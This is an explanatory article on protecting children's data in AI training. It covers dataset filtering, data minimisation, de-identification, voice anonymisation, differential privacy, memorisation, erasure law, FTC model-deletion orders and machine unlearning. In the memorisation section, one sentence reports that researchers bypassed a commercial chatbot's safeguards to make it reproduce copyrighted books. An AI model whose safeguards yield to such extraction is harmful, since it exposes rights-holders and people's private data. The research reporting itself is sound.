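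A developer could discard every image in which software detects a face. In the random sample from CommonPool, this would have removed about a quarter of the images but left the 48 clear pictures of young children. The faces that the software missed also looked younger on average, according to Amazon's age estimates, although Hong and colleagues warn that those estimates are unreliable. Estimating the age of each face and discarding only the children would keep more data, but age estimates have errors of several years on official photographs and would probably be worse on small, dark pictures from the web.

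**Children's websites.** Excluding sites made for children removes little data about children. Hong and colleagues looked up 100,000 of CommonPool's web domains in a commercial directory, which classed 493 as safe for children. These domains supplied nearly 13,000 images, mostly of toys and cartoons, and a third of the images came from a forum about radio-controlled models. The researchers then checked 52 sites belonging to members of COPPA certification schemes. Of 315 images from these sites, only 14 showed a child's face and 14 included a name. The birth certificates and passports in CommonPool tended to come from news articles and blogs, which no list of children's sites would include. Excluding schools' sites should work better, because schools publish photographs of pupils.

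**Stated ages and names.** Software can search captions and posts for phrases such as "aged 4" or "I'm in fifth grade". It would probably catch the photograph of the boys in Perth. This filtering is the most valuable kind because a child whose name, age and preschool appear beside her picture is the easiest to trace. But it would miss a child who asks a forum about fractions without mentioning her age, and it would also flag novels, news reports and adults' memories of school. The tool that Hong and colleagues used to find personal details often flagged random strings of numbers as identity numbers, so they had to check the results by hand, which a developer can't do for billions of entries.

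A developer who applied all of these filters would remove many identifiable children but leave an unknown number behind. The developer could estimate that number by having people check a random sample of the remaining data, then publish the rate with its margin of error. For CommonPool, reviewers could spend more than a minute on each of 100,000 images in two thousand hours. This would cost little compared with training a large model, and a company could do the same for a private collection that outsiders can't inspect.

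## How can a model learn from children while less is stored?

Nearly all of a reading tutor's users are children, so the company that makes it doesn't need to search its data for them, but it does have to decide how much of their data to keep. Suppose 20,000 pupils each read aloud to the tutor for 10 minutes on 150 days of the year, producing 500,000 hours of audio. Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 sound measurements per second (16 kHz), each stored in two bytes (16 bits). An hour of audio therefore fills about 115 megabytes, and the whole year about 58 terabytes.

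The company wants to fine-tune its recogniser, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of its task. Researchers have cut error rates on children's speech substantially with roughly 50 to 150 hours of recordings, so 200 hours is a realistic amount. A random sample of that size is 0.04% of the year's audio. The tutor must process the other 499,800 hours to mark the pupils' reading, but the company doesn't have to store them.

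| Stage | What the company can do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Record only while a passage is on the screen, and ask for a school year instead of a date of birth | Free conversation and exact ages |
| Marking | Run the recogniser on the tablet and delete the audio at once | The accuracy of larger models |
| Storage | Keep a transcript or a list of misread words | The chance to listen again |
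| Choosing training data | Keep a small sample | Most examples of rare voices |
| Labelling | Remove names, and let a few staff listen without downloading | Some speed and context |
| After training | Delete the sample on a fixed date | Comparisons with later models |

The company can choose its sample before the pupils start reading. They will complete three million sessions in the year, and 200 hours is 1,200 sessions, so each tablet can upload one session in 2,500 at random and delete the rest after marking them. If the company uploads everything and chooses later, it takes in about 384 gigabytes every school day, and a thief or a curious employee could copy any of it before the deletion program runs. COPPA requires a deletion date for whatever the company keeps, but the company doesn't have to search its backups for recordings that never left the tablet.

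### Which 200 hours?

A random sample of 1,200 whole sessions, or 200 hours of audio, would include nearly 1,200 different pupils. The company could instead take 200 hours as 72,000 ten-second clips, which would come from more than 19,000 pupils. The model would have many more voices to learn from, but the company would store almost every pupil's voice. Whole sessions are probably the better choice, since they would provide nearly as many speakers as MyST, a set of science-tutor recordings that many researchers use, which has only 1,371.

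Random sampling works badly for rare voices. If 20 of the 20,000 pupils share an accent, the sample will contain about one of their sessions on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. If 1% of pupils stammer, the sample will contain about two hours of their reading, compared with 5,000 hours in the full archive. The company could sample more heavily from these pupils, but it would need to know who they are, and a list of children who stammer is health data.

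### Keeping the audio on the device

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, tried to lower this rate on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. They fine-tuned the smallest English version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on about 144 hours from MyST. Its error rate on other MyST recordings fell from 28.0% to 15.9%, and it transcribed a nine-second clip in under four seconds.

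A version of Whisper six times as large reached a word error rate of 13.0%, but it took about 17 seconds to process the same clip and heated the processor until the computer slowed down. On this hardware, keeping children's voices on the device therefore meant about three more errors per hundred words. A school tablet is usually more powerful, so the increase there should be smaller.

Phones can also run models that identify individual speech sounds, which a tutor needs to tell a child how she mispronounced a word. In *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training*, Arboleda, Hjelmeset and colleagues (2026) built a 360-megabyte model that works offline after the first download. It got about 31% of phonetic symbols wrong, roughly four percentage points more than competition entries with 90 times as many parameters. Training it to guess the speaker's age group as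 well as the sounds greatly improved its accuracy on the sounds, even though its guesses about age were poor.

A company that processes all audio on the device won't find out which words its recogniser gets wrong unless it also collects some recordings for testing. Neither team needed audio from its own users, because other children had already contributed recordings to research collections.

### Keeping something other than audio

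If the pupils read about 100 words a minute, transcripts of the whole year would fill less than 20 gigabytes, and nobody could recognise a child's voice from them. They would still contain anything personal the children said. They would also preserve the speech recogniser's mistakes, which nobody could correct once the audio was deleted.

A word-level transcript also loses how a child spoke. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading-screening system for young pupils and gives the example of a child who reads "dog" with the wrong vowel. Word-level scoring marks the word as correct, although a speech therapist would want to know about the vowel. The system therefore runs a second recogniser for speech sounds. A company could store that recogniser's output too, but it would have to decide to do so before deleting the audio.

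In *Children's Speech Recognition through Discrete Token Enhancement*, Sukhadia and Chowdhury (2024) tried a compromise between text and sound by converting speech into discrete tokens. Each token is a code number, taken from a fixed list, that stands for a short stretch of sound. A recogniser trained on the tokens was nearly as accurate as a conventional one, with about 83% fewer parameters. They suggest that tokens could ease privacy concerns by leaving out sensitive information. But tokens that preserve a child's pronunciation may also preserve clues to the child's identity. A company should try to match tokens to speakers before it treats tokens as safer than audio.

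Labelling is harder to minimise, because someone usually has to listen to the recordings. In a reading exercise, however, the software already has the text the child was asked to read. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognisers' output with the text given to Dutch children, and accepted a recording as correctly read when the two matched. This method accepted 42.0% of recordings in one collection and 18.1% in another, and at least 98.3% of the accepted recordings had been read correctly. Fewer strangers would need to hear the children, but the accepted recordings come from fluent readers whose speech the recogniser already transcribes accurately. A company that trained only on those recordings would leave out the children who most need a better tutor.

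### Finding names in pupils' writing

In schoolwork, the personal details are in the text itself. Developers judge software that removes these details by its recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its redactions that are correct. Missed identifiers expose children, and too many wrong redactions make the text less useful for training.

The software that one American tutoring platform used to remove personal details often missed names and often redacted the wrong text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,000 of the platform's sessions with the help of a language model. It found that the software, Microsoft's free Presidio, had missed 159 names. In one simulated example, Presidio misses the name in "hey olivia" because it isn't capitalised. Of the 4,648 messages Presidio had redacted,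 65% contained wrong redactions. It had apparently removed the digits after a decimal point because they looked like a driving licence number.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, built a system that redacts transcripts in two steps. Small models and fixed rules first mark everything that might identify someone, including many false alarms. A larger language model then reads the surrounding conversation and decides whether to redact each candidate from the small models, so that it removes "Riemann" when it is a pupil's name but keeps it in "Riemann sums". The system runs on one powerful laptop, so no transcript has to leave the institution. They tested it on 200 tutoring conversations with school pupils, 100 from each of two platforms.

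| Software | Recall on the two platforms | Precision on the two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 82% and 91% | 15% and 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's commercial model | 77% and 39% | 96% and 98% |
| Local two-stage system | 98% and 98% | 93% and 95% |

The comparison favours the local system, because the researchers trained it on 1,105 conversations from the same platforms, while Gemini had no examples. They also counted a name as found if the software caught any part of it, so a surname could remain in the text even when the name counted as found. In a harder set of conversations, where pupils shared names with people in the maths problems, recall fell to 89% on one platform and 95% on the other.

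Software that removes identifying details from essays has been tested mainly on adults' writing. Holmes, Crossley and colleagues, in *PIILO*, trained a model on essays from an online university course and found 84% of the names in essays held back for testing. Ji, Shen and colleagues, in *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on writing from the same course and found 96% of identifiers. Their method sends the unredacted essays to OpenAI, a disclosure that a school would have to justify. Neither result shows how well the software would work on a nine-year-old's spelling.

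If software with 98% recall processes 1,000 essays that each mention one name, about 20 names remain, and one of them may appear in an account of a parent's arrest. A repeated name is more likely to be missed at least once. At 95% recall, the chance is about 40% for a name that occurs ten times, assuming the misses are independent. Ji and colleagues also cite research showing that standard tools miss African and Asian names more often than others, which would leave some children more exposed than their classmates, though their own fine-tuned model showed little difference between cultural groups.

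Blacking out the detected names draws attention to the missed ones, since any name still visible must be real. Holmes and colleagues therefore replace each detected name with an invented one, a method called hiding in plain sight. In their test, experts found fewer than 25% of the real identifiers left among the invented ones. The method can also corrupt the text when the detector has low precision, because a wrongly detected "Newton's method" might become "David's method".

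None of this software removes the story itself, which can still identify the child. If a girl writes that her father is the village's only doctor, everyone in the village will know who she is. A company could have someone check each essay for such clues, but this is expensive and gives another adult access to the child's writing.

### Disguising a child's voice

Voice anonymisation changes who seems to be speaking while keeping the words. Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026), in *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization*, use software that splits a recording into speech content, pitch and the speaker's voiceprint. The software replaces the voiceprint with one from a set of 16 artificial childlike voices and generates new audio from the original content and pitch and the new voiceprint. Earlier systems often made children sound like adults, which would defeat the purpose of collecting children's speech.

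To measure privacy, the researchers tested whether speaker-matching software could tell that an original recording and a disguised one came from the same child. They report the equal error rate, which is the software's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. A higher rate means better privacy, and guessing would give 50%. They also measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong before and after the recordings were disguised.

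| Speakers | Matching error, before and after | Word error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| American, aged 8–11 | 15% and 45% | 14.6% and 16.6% |
| Indian accents, aged 7–11 | 0.01% and 41% | 12.7% and 15.7% |
| Mandarin accents, aged 6–10 | 4% and 40% | 27.3% and 43.4% |
| Mandarin accents, aged 11–15 | 2% and 38% | 12.0% and 23.6% |

Anonymisation is a good trade-off for the American children, because the recogniser makes two more errors per hundred words and matching recordings to speakers becomes little better than guessing. Accuracy falls far more for the younger children with Mandarin accents. The recogniser already got more than a quarter of their words wrong, and after anonymisation it got more than two-fifths wrong. A company that disguised every recording in the same way would damage its data most for the pupils whose speech its recogniser already handles worst.

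The privacy figures are probably too favourable, because the matching software was trained mainly on adults' voices. Tushar and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker, such as one who trained on children's disguised voices, might do better. Disguising a voice also doesn't change the words, so a child who says her name and school is still easy to identify. A company would have to remove those words as well.

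### Training without collecting the recordings

In federated learning, the recordings stay on the devices and the company sends the model to them. Each tablet trains its copy on the recordings it holds and returns only the changes to the parameters. A server averages the changes from many tablets, updates the model and sends it out again. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) reports word error rates at worst about 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than with central training, on English, German and French speech.

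Those recordings did not come from children, whose speech is likely to be harder to recognise. In *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied two other groups whose speech recognisers often transcribe wrongly: elderly people and people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles. They warn that federated learning makes scarce data and differences between speakers harder to handle. Their adjustments lowered the error rate by at most 0.55 percentage points compared with the standard federated method.

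Labelling is another obstacle for the reading tutor. The tablet has a record of the passage the girl was supposed to read, but not of the words she misread, and nobody can listen to the recording without defeating the purpose. The tablet also has to store the audio until training finishes, and 30 children in a classroom may share that tablet.

The returned changes can reveal the recordings too. In *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a partly intelligible version of one man's recording from the parameter updates it produced. They attacked only one recording, so the result shows that such a leak is possible but not how often it would happen. A server can reduce the risk by using encryption that lets it see only the total of many devices' changes. The finished model could still memorise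 something a child said, a problem that differential privacy addresses.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

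$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

The probability of getting any kind of model is therefore nearly the same whether or not the girl's data were in the training set. A smaller ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection. Apart from the small allowance δ (delta), her data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by up to 2.7 when ε = 1.

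Developers usually limit how much a model retains from each recording by changing the training program. At each step, the program calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise. The limit stops one unusual recording from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

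The guarantee depends on what counts as "one person's data". If D and D′ differ by one recording, the method protects that recording. *Federated Marginal Personalization for ASR Rescoring* (2020) argues for protecting a user's whole history, because someone may say the same sensitive word many times. A pupil who reads to the tutor on 150 days has 150 recordings. If the company protects each one with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the child can be as weak as ε = 15, which allows her data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than three million. To protect the child, the program must limit the combined effect of all her recordings. This is easier if the company keeps only one session per pupil, but the program must still treat that session as one unit if it is cut into short clips.

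Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. They trained models to recognise speech disorders from about 200 hours of recordings of 2,839 German speakers, nearly 1,400 of whom were under 15. Accuracy was 99.1% without differential privacy and 95.3% with it, at ε = 7.51 and δ = 0.001.

Accuracy fell more for some groups than for others. Among under-15s with a cleft lip and palate, it fell from 99.8% to 96.1%, and among people aged 15 to 29 with the same condition, from 97.8% to 87.4%. The training set contained 290 of the younger patients and 37 of the older ones. Differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, because the noise that hides an individual also hides patterns that few people share. In the reading tutor's sample, pupils with rare accents would be such a group.

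The researchers call this a strong level of privacy, but that overstates it. An ε of 7.51 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1,800. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this worst case, but it is still a weak promise to make to a parent. The δ is also loose for a training set of 1,979 speakers. A program could satisfy it while giving each speaker a one-in-a-thousand chance of having their recordings published in full, which would expose about two people on average.

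Stronger privacy settings (lower ε) reduce accuracy more. At ε = 0.87, the model's accuracy on healthy under-15s fell from 99.6% to 85.2%. The loss can also be large when the dataset is small. With only 100 Spanish speakers and ε = 7.42, accuracy at detecting Parkinson's disease fell from 81.8% to 69.5%. Starting from a model already trained on 360 hours of ordinary English speech raised it to 78.8%, even with a stricter ε of 4.39. A developer of children's software could likewise train first on data from consenting adults and save the privacy budget for fine-tuning on children's data. However, these experiments concern the diagnosis of disorders, and transcribing a child's words is harder and may lose more accuracy.

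### Inventing the data

A company can also train on synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes synthetic educational data as an alternative to anonymising pupils' records. For example, a program could generate 10,000 essays with typical spelling mistakes, none of them written by a child.

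If the generator learned from real pupils' essays, it may have memorised passages from them, so the company should search its output for close copies. If it learned from adults' writing, the essays it produces for nine-year-olds may contain mistakes that real nine-year-olds don't make. Zhou and colleagues warn that unrealistic synthetic text can make detection software seem better than it is. A company can therefore use synthetic essays to build a tool, but it still needs some real ones, used with permission, to test whether it works.

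### Can too little data harm children?

The main objection to minimisation is that it may leave children with worse software. Speech recognisers are trained mostly on adult voices, and children have higher voices, less consistent pronunciation and more false starts. A reading tutor with a 10% word error rate makes about 100 mistakes in a ten-minute session of 1,000 words, and some may lead it to correct a child who was right. The tutor can avoid some of these mistakes because it has the text of the passage, but a screening test that makes similar mistakes could send the wrong children for extra help.

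Speech recognition is now much closer to being as accurate for children as for adults, at least for older children, after progress in 2026. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* describes a competition to improve recognition of children's speech, and an open model that the organisers built from the winning entries. The model's word error rate is 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% at 12 and over. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, put the rate for the best recognisers of adult speech below 10%, so the remaining gap is mostly for the youngest children.

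Speech recognition errors also depend on factors other than age. The winning entry got 19.4% of words wrong overall, but about 48% in its developer's tests on noisy classroom recordings. Noise affects recognition of adults' speech too, though less. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children in recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. The rate can exceed 100% because words the system adds count as errors. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found more errors for children with more severe autism symptoms, both in those aged eight or younger and in older children.

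A developer can fine-tune a speech recogniser trained mainly on adults instead of teaching a model English from children's recordings alone. Dong and colleagues did this with about 17,500 children's recordings from MyST, probably 50 to 75 hours. The recogniser's word error rate fell from 13.9% to 8.8%, and a similar process cut errors on speech sounds from 41.7% to 23.0%. This is good evidence that a company can make large gains with far less than 500,000 hours of recordings. But a model about half the size did almost as well, which the researchers take as a sign that more data would now help more than a larger model.

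Mitchell DeHaven, one of the winners in the competition's noisy-classroom category, used synthetic speech as extra training data. He generated it from a list of words that speech therapists use in assessments, so no child had to record them. It is unclear how much the synthetic speech contributed to his win, because he also used the real recordings. Synthetic speech seems most useful for adding words that a dataset lacks. It is less likely to supply an unfamiliar accent or speech disorder, since the generator would first have to learn that from real speakers.

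Flasterstein and colleagues agree that more children's speech would probably improve the models. The competition's data came to about 515 hours, which is small for machine learning. They think the most direct approach is to collect or label the kinds of recordings on which models perform worst, such as those of younger children, speakers of certain dialects and children in noisy rooms.

The reading company could reply that its archive already contains all these voices. It could also use them without paying for transcription, through self-supervised learning. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* explains that a model can learn the patterns of speech by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and then needs fewer labelled ones. Keeping everything therefore has a real advantage, though nobody can say in advance how large it would be. But the company would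 have to store a year of recordings from 20,000 children to reach the few hundred whom its recogniser serves badly.

The company could instead ask the few hundred pupils who stammer. If 50 of them each contributed an hour, it would have 50 hours of their speech rather than the two it could expect from a random sample, and it could record the other 150 hours from pupils chosen at random. Speech therapists could pass the invitation to families, so the company would not need to screen every pupil for a stammer.

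The company would still miss groups it hadn't thought of. Speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, so every tablet could count its low-confidence words and send only the total for the school. A high total might come from a noisy classroom or a weak microphone, but it might also come from an accent that was rare in the training data, and the company could then ask that school's families for recordings.

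## What happens when a model was trained on data that must be deleted?

Suppose the reading company's 200-hour sample includes a session from the seven-year-old girl. The company fine-tunes its recogniser on the sample, and a month later her father asks it to delete all her data. An engineer can erase the audio file in seconds, but the recogniser will work exactly as before, because a model doesn't use its training files when it runs.

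Deleting a child's record doesn't change a model already trained on it, just as it doesn't change an average already calculated from it. If ten pupils read 96 words a minute on average and a company erases the record of a girl who read 150, its report still shows 96 until someone recalculates the average. The company can work out the new average, 90, by subtraction because it knows what each pupil added to the total. It can't do the same with a model, because each training step adjusts parameters that earlier steps have already changed, so her record also affected what the model learned from every record after it.

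### How much do models memorise?

Most of what the recogniser learns from the girl is general, such as how young children pronounce "th". A model can also memorise particular training examples, which means it retains them in a way that lets someone reproduce them or detect that the developer used them.

Researchers have measured memorisation most often in text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked 1,800 possible copies in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 came word for word from its training data. Some included names, phone numbers and addresses. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*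 (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce some famous books almost in full.

A large model is much less likely to repeat a pupil's essay than those books, because the books exist in many copies online and the essay usually exists in only one. The risk rises if a company fine-tunes a model with many passes over a few thousand essays.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on images that LAION linked to. They recovered near-copies of 109. LAION's claim that models could not reproduce personal data image for image was therefore too broad, although a family photograph posted once is far less likely to be reproduced than a picture with hundreds of copies.

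Speech recognisers can leak training data too. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and colleagues recovered the correct name from a recogniser trained on audiobooks in 11.8% of attempts.

Detecting whether a developer trained a model on a particular text is often hard. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran unusually powerful tests on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets*. Given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, the tests would identify the training passage less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. A family that suspects a company of training on their daughter's chats probably can't prove it by questioning the chatbot.

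### Who can demand deletion?

COPPA gives parents a right to have their child's data deleted, but the Rule doesn't mention models. It treats data as deleted if no one can retrieve it in the normal course of business, so the reading company could argue that its recogniser, which only transcribes new speech, holds no retrievable data. That argument would be much weaker for a chatbot that gives a child's address to anyone who asks.

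Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased on several grounds, including unlawful processing, withdrawal of consent when the company has no other legal ground for processing, and a successful objection to the processing. The company must normally respond within a month. It must also tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

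Article 17(1)(f) adds a ground for erasing data that a company collected when it offered an online service directly to a child. The person doesn't have to show wrongdoing and, as Recital 65 confirms, can use the right as an adult. A 20-year-old could therefore have recordings of her reading as a child erased, even though her father had agreed to them. But the provision refers to Article 8(1), which concerns consent, so a company that relied on legitimate interests might dispute that it applies. It doesn't cover scraped photographs, because the scraper offered the child no service. The child's family would have to object or show that the scraping was unlawful.

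The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair. A university that trains a speech recogniser on toddlers' speech might rely on the research exception, but a company improving a commercial product would find that harder.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a model stores personal data, the right to erasure can apply to the model as well as the training files. European regulators have disagreed about whether models store such data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 requires a case-by-case assessment, and treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous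 only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

The evidence better supports the Board's test, since some models reproduce personal details and others almost certainly don't. The test also requires the developer to test the model and document the results. California's legislature reached a similar position in a 2024 amendment to its privacy law, which states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

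A regulator can also act against a model because of how the developer built it. The Board's opinion allows authorities to order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model, if that is proportionate. In the United States, the FTC has obtained such orders without deciding whether a model contains anyone's data. It reasons that the company shouldn't keep the model because it is a product of the unlawful collection.

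The law firm Mintz (2024) traces these model deletion orders to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook users' data without permission. In January 2021 the agency gave Everalbum, a photo app, 90 days to destroy models built with unlawfully collected user data.

### WW and Kurbo

Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Children recorded their food, exercise and weight, and the app collected their names, email addresses and birth dates. The FTC (2022) alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of users who had made that claim later corrected their birth dates to show they were under 13. The companies let them keep using the app until the FTC's staff intervened.

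A revised sign-up page in 2020 still had no way to check whether someone claiming to be a parent was one. Some parents could see the notice about data collection only by clicking one link in a string of links. The companies at first kept children's data indefinitely and later kept it for three years, even if the account was inactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

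On 3 March 2022, a court approved the settlement, which included a $1.5 million penalty. The companies had 30 days to destroy personal information from accounts unless a parent had received a notice and given verifiable consent. They had 90 days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with children's data from Kurbo, and had to confirm this in a sworn statement. In future, they could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child's last entry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* calls this the first model deletion order in a COPPA case.

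The order's definition of an affected model covers any model built with children's data from Kurbo, including data from families who had consented. The FTC's announcement describes a narrower duty, which applies only to models that used illegally collected data. The later Edmodo order removed this ambiguity by covering only data collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation.

Neither the FTC nor the companies appear to have said publicly which models, if any, the companies destroyed. The case shows that the FTC would ask for this remedy, but not how much it costs a company or whether anyone checked that the companies complied.

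### Amazon's Alexa

The Alexa case concerned what Amazon did with children's data after collecting it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles on the voice assistant. Amazon kept a recording and transcript of each request forever by default, and used both to improve Alexa. Children's recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand young voices.

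Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's Alexa recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript, which it could still use to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, so the parent could reasonably think Amazon had deleted both. From August 2018 to September 2019, about 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need for that access.

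Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review the recordings and improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that none of the three purposes requires keeping recordings forever. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In its public response, it said that it had discussed COPPA with the FTC before launching the children's service and that parents could choose whether it kept any recordings.

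A federal court entered the settlement in *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023) on 19 July 2023, with a penalty of $25 million. Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, according to the complaint, so the penalty equalled about 35 minutes of revenue.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete children's data when a parent asks. Amazon must also find child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless the parent wants to keep them or the child starts using the profile again. It may not use deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models, inferences and services improved by the data. But this ban does not limit Amazon's use of data products created before the deletion.

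| | Kurbo | Alexa |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Collecting children's data without valid consent | Keeping data too long and not fully deleting them on request |
| Penalty | $1.5 million | $25 million |
| Stored data | Destroy within 30 days unless a parent consents | Delete on request or after 18 months without use |
| Existing models | Destroy within 90 days | Amazon may keep using them |
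| New models | No use of the old data without consent | No use of deleted data |

When the FTC announced its case against Amazon, it said that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order enforces that principle only for future training, so Amazon kept whatever Alexa had already learned from transcripts that parents believed they had deleted.

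The difference has two plausible explanations. Kurbo allegedly had no right to collect much of its data, while the main charge against Amazon was that it kept data too long. Children's requests to Alexa were also mixed with those of millions of adults, so an order to destroy its models would have affected far more people than an order against a weight-loss app. Neither explains why the FTC didn't require Amazon to exclude the transcripts the next time it trained its models from scratch and to retire the old models by a set date.

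### Model deletion since 2025

The FTC does not appear to have obtained a model deletion order involving children's data in 2025 or 2026. A 2025 settlement requires a toy robot maker to delete personal information collected in breach of COPPA (Alston & Bird, 2025). In December 2025 the agency proposed an order against Illuminate Education, which had stored pupils' data without adequate safeguards. According to Melton, the proposed order requires the company to delete data it doesn't need. *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a June order with similar terms, apparently in the same case, over a breach that exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students. The Illuminate case was about poor security, so deleting models would have been an odd remedy.

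The agency's attitude to the remedy also seems to have changed. The FTC's 2026 settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match required no data deletion, according to Law360, which quotes FTC commissioner Meador as saying that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, as a burden on innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. Neither case concerned children, and Meador said that no option had been ruled out. In September, a judge rejected a $400 million settlement in a major COPPA case against TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

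State attorneys general have taken up the idea in a bankruptcy court. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and offered its models, training data and users' conversations for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that a company formed a day before bidding offered $10 million, and that the deal would put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

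On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They cited earlier FTC cases, including Kurbo, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI improved its model with personal disclosures from minors and did not get verifiable parental consent for those under 13. The company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where the training data transferred for each model came from and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale, which is due to begin with an auction on 1 December, until someone has examined how the company built the models.

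If those records are accurate, they would help a court identify the affected models. But excluding a model from a sale doesn't destroy it, so the judge would still have to decide what happens to it.

### How can a developer remove one child's data?

#### Retraining from scratch

The most certain method is to return to a version of the model from before the child's data was added and retrain it without that data. This is easy for the reading company because the girl's recording was used only in fine-tuning. Engineers can start from the original recogniser and repeat the 200 hours of training without her ten minutes, probably for a few hundred dollars at most. Repeating the full training of a leading chatbot could cost hundreds of millions, so no developer will do it for each request. Developers can instead collect requests, leave all the affected data out of the next version and retire the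 old model on a fixed date.

Keeping less data also means fewer retrainings. Only about 1,200 of the company's 20,000 pupils are in its sample, so around 94% of deletion requests would not affect the model.

#### Retraining part of a divided dataset

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the training data into separate groups, training one model on each, and combining the models' answers, for example by a vote. If a family asks for deletion, only the model trained on that child's group has to be retrained. The developer also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the child's data was used. In the paper's tests, this was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times as fast on a large and difficult image dataset.

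The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If the reading company divides its sample into four groups of 50 hours, one request means retraining a quarter of the system. With S equal groups and K requests from randomly chosen children, the expected number of groups to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

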